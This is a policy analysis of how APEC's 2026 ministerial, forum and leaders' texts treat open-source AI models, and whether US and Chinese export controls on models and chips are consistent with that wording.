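In paragraph 15 of APEC (2026), the ministers "note the important role of trusted open-source approaches" in innovation. In diplomatic drafting, "note" is much weaker than "welcome" or "endorse". The ministers encourage governments to back "open-source models and projects", provided that these have "strong security assurance through development and deployment", and to respect security, data protection and intellectual property rights in doing so. They also encourage cooperation with open-source communities.

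The ministers did not define "open source". The term probably includes China's open-weight models, since the Chinese chairman is unlikely to have meant to exclude them. "Support" is just as vague, since a government could support open models by funding them, using them in its own offices, or leaving their developers alone.

"Security assurance" is more open to conflicting readings. Engineers use "assurance" to mean evidence that a system is secure, such as test results and outside audits. A statement issued the next day repeats the sentence, but its Chinese version uses a phrase closer to "strong safeguards" (APEC (2026)). The word it uses for security, 安全, also means safety. An American official following the English text could therefore ask a developer for proof that hackers cannot tamper with a model, while a Chinese official following the Chinese text could ask for measures against a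 much wider range of harm.

The requirement that assurance continue "through" deployment fits open-weight models badly. A developer can test a model before publishing it and explain how to run it safely. After that, strangers deploy it, and some of them will remove its safeguards. Read strictly, the sentence would cover hardly any open-weight model. A more workable reading makes the developer responsible for the model until release, and whoever runs it, such as a bank or a cloud company, responsible afterwards. The ministers did not choose between these readings.

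### Different policies and voluntary sharing

Paragraph 3 also affects how much a government can restrict. In it, the ministers acknowledge members' "different approaches to their respective digital and AI policies", which is the 2025 phrase with "digital" added. Any member can answer criticism by describing its policy as its own approach, whether that policy is a US export order or a Chinese licensing system.

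In paragraph 11, the ministers encourage governments to promote the voluntary sharing of AI knowledge and technologies "on mutually acceptable terms", to make AI tools easier for members to get. Because the sharing is voluntary, a company like Anthropic or Alibaba doesn't have to hand over anything, and the condition about terms lets it set a price. Unlike paragraph 15, paragraph 11 has no exception for security.

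The ministers made firmer commitments on less contentious subjects.

| Subject | What the ministers undertook |
|---|---|
| Open-source models with strong security assurance | Encourage governments to support them |
| Open-source communities | Encourage governments to cooperate with them |
| AI knowledge and technologies | Encourage governments to promote voluntary sharing |
| Flow of data | "Will" continue to cooperate |
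| Digital skills | Reaffirm a commitment to equip people with them |
| Continued foreign access to a model | Nothing |

The last row matters most to a foreign business. In Chengdu, no government promised to keep a model available, give notice before restricting one, or explain a restriction afterwards.

### The forum statement of 24 July

China held a separate APEC forum on AI in Chengdu the next day. Business leaders, researchers and international organisations attended alongside ministers and officials, according to APEC's summary of the event. Their *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (APEC, 2026) repeats the sentence about supporting open-source models, with the same three qualifiers. It leaves out the ministers' remark about trusted open-source approaches and their encouragement to work with open-source communities.

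In the forum statement, "models" plainly means AI models, because the word appears under a heading on AI innovation, just after praise for market-oriented policies. Chengdu's paragraph 15 is less clear, because it uses the word in a passage about digital technology in general.

The forum statement has no equivalent of paragraph 3. Its reference to members' "diverse needs" is a reason to help poorer economies and a weaker justification for restricting exports. It also omits the passage on voluntary sharing, and it promises continued support for all members to take part in the AI economy. Taken alone, it is slightly more favorable to countries that want access.

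Chen and Cui (2026) called it a "roadmap" in *AI Cooperation Priorities Outlined for Asia-Pacific*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. That term is too strong, because the statement has no targets or dates. Its main concrete commitment is to organise discussions of AI policy at the plenary meetings of APEC's Digital Economy Steering Group.

### What analysts made of it

Wei Sun, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, told The News it was significant that Washington and Beijing had both embraced trusted open-source AI. She thought the phrase "strong security assurance" would help governments that are nervous about open models but want to test and use them. In her view, the debate had moved from open versus closed models to which country's or company's ecosystem regulators and businesses would trust.

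Winston Ma, who teaches law at New York University, saw a sign that the region was moving towards open-weight systems tied to state-sponsored energy, telecoms and digital infrastructure. The statement's layout gives this some support, because paragraph 15 shares a heading with a paragraph on investment in connectivity and energy. But the investment paragraph is addressed to investors and venture capital firms, and its stated concern is finance for small companies. Ma may well be right about China, where the state is closely involved in such infrastructure, but the ministers did not agree to this approach for the region.

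Sun's reading fits the text better and also suggests why Washington could sign. An unqualified endorsement of open source in July 2026 would have come close to promoting Qwen and Kimi, when the Trump administration wanted the world to build on American models. The word "trusted" lets American officials praise open source and still advise other governments against a particular Chinese model. Chinese officials can use the same word to say that their models are the trustworthy ones, since Washington has never switched them off.

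### The Shenzhen leaders' meeting

China tried to get the leaders to endorse a text on AI as well. At a meeting of senior officials in Dalian in August, it proposed that the November summit produce an outcome on AI and the digital economy, according to APEC's report. Shortly before the summit, it was proposing a leaders' statement on how AI and the digital economy could improve people's lives, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad.

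The leaders met in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November and adopted a statement about "emerging technologies", jobs and prosperity. In the text published by Xinhua, AI appears only in the title of the 2025 Initiative. The leaders wrote about retraining workers and helping small firms use digital tools, and did not mention open source.

Their main declaration, APEC's *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026), known in English as the Shenzhen Outlook, has a long section on innovation that does not mention open source either. The section names AI twice, once in a warning about people who deliberately misuse it and once in the title of the Initiative. The leaders did recognise the importance of respecting intellectual property in digital and emerging technologies. This was one of Chengdu's qualifiers, but the declaration does not include the encouragement it had qualified.

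| APEC text | Date | Issued by | On open source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Initiative | 1 November 2025 | Leaders | No mention |
| Chengdu Statement | 23 July 2026 | Digital ministers | Encourages support, with qualifiers, and work with open-source communities |
| Forum statement | 24 July 2026 | AI forum | Encourages support, with the same qualifiers |
| Shenzhen Outlook | 19 November 2026 | Leaders | No mention in the section on innovation |
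| Statement on emerging technologies | 19 November 2026 | Leaders | No mention |

The Outlook may lack a paragraph on open source because APEC members disagreed over vocabulary, rather than because Washington or Beijing had turned against open source by November. Taiwan's delegation said the day before the Outlook's adoption that members were still arguing over concepts and terms, including "AI" and "SI", according to UDN's *APEC「深圳展望」出爐 提供應鏈韌性、AI合作等方向* (2026). "SI" probably means superintelligence, a word the White House had used in the title of its September accord with AI companies. If members could not agree on basic terms, they were unlikely to agree on a paragraph about releasing models openly. The delegation added that this was not simply a fight between the United States and China, and that APEC negotiations often run to the last minute.

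Accounts of the result vary a good deal. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, hailed the Outlook as the most consequential achievement in APEC's history, according to The Standard's *Chinese Foreign Minister hails 'Shenzhen Outlook' as milestone as APEC summit concludes* (2026). City News Service's *APEC Leaders Adopt Shenzhen Outlook on Trade Digitalization, Supply Chains, AI* (2026) described a four-year roadmap that included AI governance. *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026), from the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, noted how little there was on AI, which it called a major point of contention between China and the United States. ABC Color's account is more accurate. The four-year period belongs to a separate framework on digital trade, and on AI governance the leaders mostly praised discussions APEC was already holding.

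Business leaders, who do not speak for governments, were less cautious. At their own summit on 18 November, they issued a Shenzhen Initiative calling for open and inclusive AI development, as UDN's *30年來首次！APEC深圳倡議出爐 倡深化AI合作、削減非關稅壁壘* (2026) reports.

### Xi, Trump and the talks between their governments

In *Building an Asia-Pacific Community and Writing a New Chapter*, Xi (2026) told the other leaders at the summit that the digital economy and AI were the engines of innovation-driven growth, and asked them to "build an open ecosystem for innovation" and encourage the broad use of AI. A year earlier he had said almost the same thing but had included cooperation on open-source technologies in the same sentence. By November 2026 China's commerce ministry was proposing to license the largest open models. The omission of open source may mean little, since Xi had praised it warmly in Shanghai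 that July, but he did not use the summit to reassure foreign users that open models would continue to be released.

Xi also called for a "nondiscriminatory environment" for technological cooperation. The day before, he had told the business summit that countries should deepen cooperation in AI, according to Gulf News' *Chinese President calls for stronger AI cooperation at APEC CEO Summit 2026* (2026). The timing helped him, because two days before that speech Washington had restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thought Xi's message would appeal to many poorer countries and sharpen the contrast with American technology policy. The Straits Times' *China's Xi calls for free and open trade at APEC summit* quotes Chen and reports that Beijing had promised to retaliate for the chip rule.

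AI was on the agenda when Trump met Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, on 19 November. ABC Color's account of the meeting focuses on Ukraine and nuclear arms cuts and mentions no agreement on AI. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, but as of early that month the summit had not yet taken place.

In September the two governments had also set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with incidents. The channel is useful once something has gone wrong, for instance if one country's model breaks into computers in the other, but it is poorly suited to deciding whether a Chinese company may use Fable or an American one may download the next Kimi. The dialogue could in principle cover access, but both governments still added controls after setting it up. MOFCOM issued its draft list in October, and BIS issued its chip rule in November.

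### The order on Fable and Mythos against the statement

The ministers' text is not binding, but it is fair to ask whether a government is doing what it encouraged others to do. The answer depends on whether the wording allows the control and whether the control makes it harder for people to get and build on AI.

As worded, paragraph 15 does not cover the June order to Anthropic, because Fable and Mythos are closed models. A government can restrict closed models while supporting open ones. The order may even have helped open source by giving foreign businesses a reason to want model weights on their own machines.

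Paragraph 11 is harder to reconcile with the Commerce Department's order. Anthropic wanted to sell access to Fable abroad and its customers wanted to buy it, so the sharing was clearly voluntary and mutually acceptable. The order stopped it, and users in Canada, Japan and Australia, all APEC economies allied with the United States, lost access along with everyone else. Since paragraph 11 has no security exception, American officials would have to rely on paragraph 3 and call the order their own approach to AI policy. They could also argue that a government can promote sharing in general while refusing it in a dangerous case. That argument is reasonable for Mythos, which even Anthropic kept from the public, but less convincing as a justification for barring all foreigners from using Fable for any purpose.

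The order ended before the ministers met, so Washington did not enforce it after signing the text. But the Commerce Department reserved the right to restore the licence requirement, and doing so now would go against an aim that the US government has endorsed.

### The voluntary US review

The American review framework is easier to reconcile with the statement, mainly because it does not apply to open-weight models. Officials have considered reviewing those models before release too. The ministers could have had such a review in mind, since testing a model before anyone can download it is the best chance to assure its security.

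Secrecy would make this difficult. An open-source project that wanted to show "strong security assurance" would need to know what counts as strong, but the White House has not published the framework. Governments elsewhere would have the same problem. The ministers in Chengdu also called for members to exchange information and best practices on risks such as the misuse of AI. The Trump administration has since told its testing centre to stop publishing reports on its reviews, so a regulator in Singapore or Chile cannot read what American testers found. Protecting the details of an unrepaired flaw is a good reason for some of this secrecy, but it does not justify withholding the general method or a short summary of the result from regulators.

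### China's draft list

China's draft is the only one of the three controls that deals directly with publishing open weights, so paragraph 15 applies to it most fully. Each of the paragraph's qualifiers covers part of the list.

The language on security supports the proposed ban on exporting AI that writes malicious code, since few people would call such a tool an open-source project with strong security assurance. The language on data protection partly supports the entries on models trained on important or core data, though many governments use the term mainly for personal privacy, while the Chinese categories concern harm to the state and the economy. Those entries are easier to defend because they exempt lawfully available data and very small amounts of important data.

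Intellectual property is a weaker justification than it looks, because respecting a company's rights means letting it decide what to do with its own work. The qualifier supports Moonshot if it refuses to sell its unpublished training code to a foreign buyer. But an official who stops Moonshot from publishing its weights is overriding the owner's choice. Beijing may have a national interest in keeping the method at home, but that is industrial policy, which the ministers did not list as a qualifier.

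This leaves security as the only ground for refusing to let a developer publish its own general-purpose model, and the draft's tests for large models measure security only indirectly. A model with two trillion parameters may or may not be able to attack computer networks, and a place in the world's top ten by user requests shows that a model is popular. Officials could answer that they use these tests only to choose which models to examine, and that they would refuse a licence only after finding a real danger. MOFCOM's promise of automatic licences for open-source releases supports that answer.

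So the draft is compatible with paragraph 15 as long as the automatic licences are issued automatically in practice. A delay of a few weeks for security tests would still be compatible, and might give "security assurance" a concrete meaning. If officials found no danger in a model but held it back to protect China's lead, they would be working against the aim of a text produced under their own minister's chairmanship.

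MOFCOM's promise of easier treatment for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization also conflicts somewhat with the better access across APEC that ministers wanted in Chengdu. An APEC economy that stays out of China's organisation could end up with slower access to Chinese technology than a non-APEC country that joins.

### Using the qualifiers against each other

Washington and Beijing can also use paragraph 15 to criticise each other. The United States accuses Moonshot of building Kimi K3 partly by distilling an Anthropic model, which MOFCOM denies. If the accusation is true, American officials can say that K3 was built without respecting intellectual property and is not the kind of open model they agreed to support. The legal case is less clear, because a developer that distils a model may break the provider's terms of use without infringing a copyright or patent.

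Beijing can reply that the United States praised open source in Chengdu and then, in November, made it harder for Chinese developers to train the models that most of the world downloads. The chip rule is consistent with the joint statement's wording because it restricts hardware and not publication. It could still affect the supply of open models more than any licence would.

The text may be useful partly because a government that banned open-weight releases outright would now have to explain why it had encouraged others to support them. That puts little pressure on Washington or Beijing, and the leaders in Shenzhen reduced it further by leaving open source out of their section on innovation.

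### Economies that depend on foreign models

Most APEC members do not build their own frontier models. They can rent access to an American model, which the provider or the US government can withdraw, or download a Chinese one, though its successor may need a licence. The Chengdu Statement does not protect them against either risk.

The American controls have already affected Canada. Canadian developers at Legion LegalTech, the company that sued over the June order, had no Canadian authority to appeal to because the US government alone made the decision.

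Shivam reported that China's October draft left businesses in India, which is outside APEC, unsure whether they could rely on future releases from DeepSeek or Alibaba.

South Korea has responded by building up its own capacity. President Lee Jae-myung wants the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada. As host in 2025, his government also announced an Asia-Pacific AI Center to train people and share information in the region, which it will fund and run itself. South Korea can plan on this scale because it is wealthy and has a large chip industry. Open weights are attractive to countries that can't, such as Papua New Guinea, because someone else has paid for the training.

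Even then, a free download may not give users much independence. Kimi K3 needs many AI chips to run, so a hospital in Port Moresby would probably use it through a foreign cloud company and could lose access if that company withdrew it. Small open models are a safer choice because they run on modest machines and mostly fall below China's size thresholds.

Smaller members can raise these questions at APEC. Its Digital Economy Steering Group is due to hold the policy discussions promised in the forum statement, and the digital ministers expect to meet again in Vietnam in 2027. At either, a member could ask what "strong security assurance" requires, or propose that governments give notice before they cut off a model that others rely on. APEC works by consensus, so Washington and Beijing would both have to agree.
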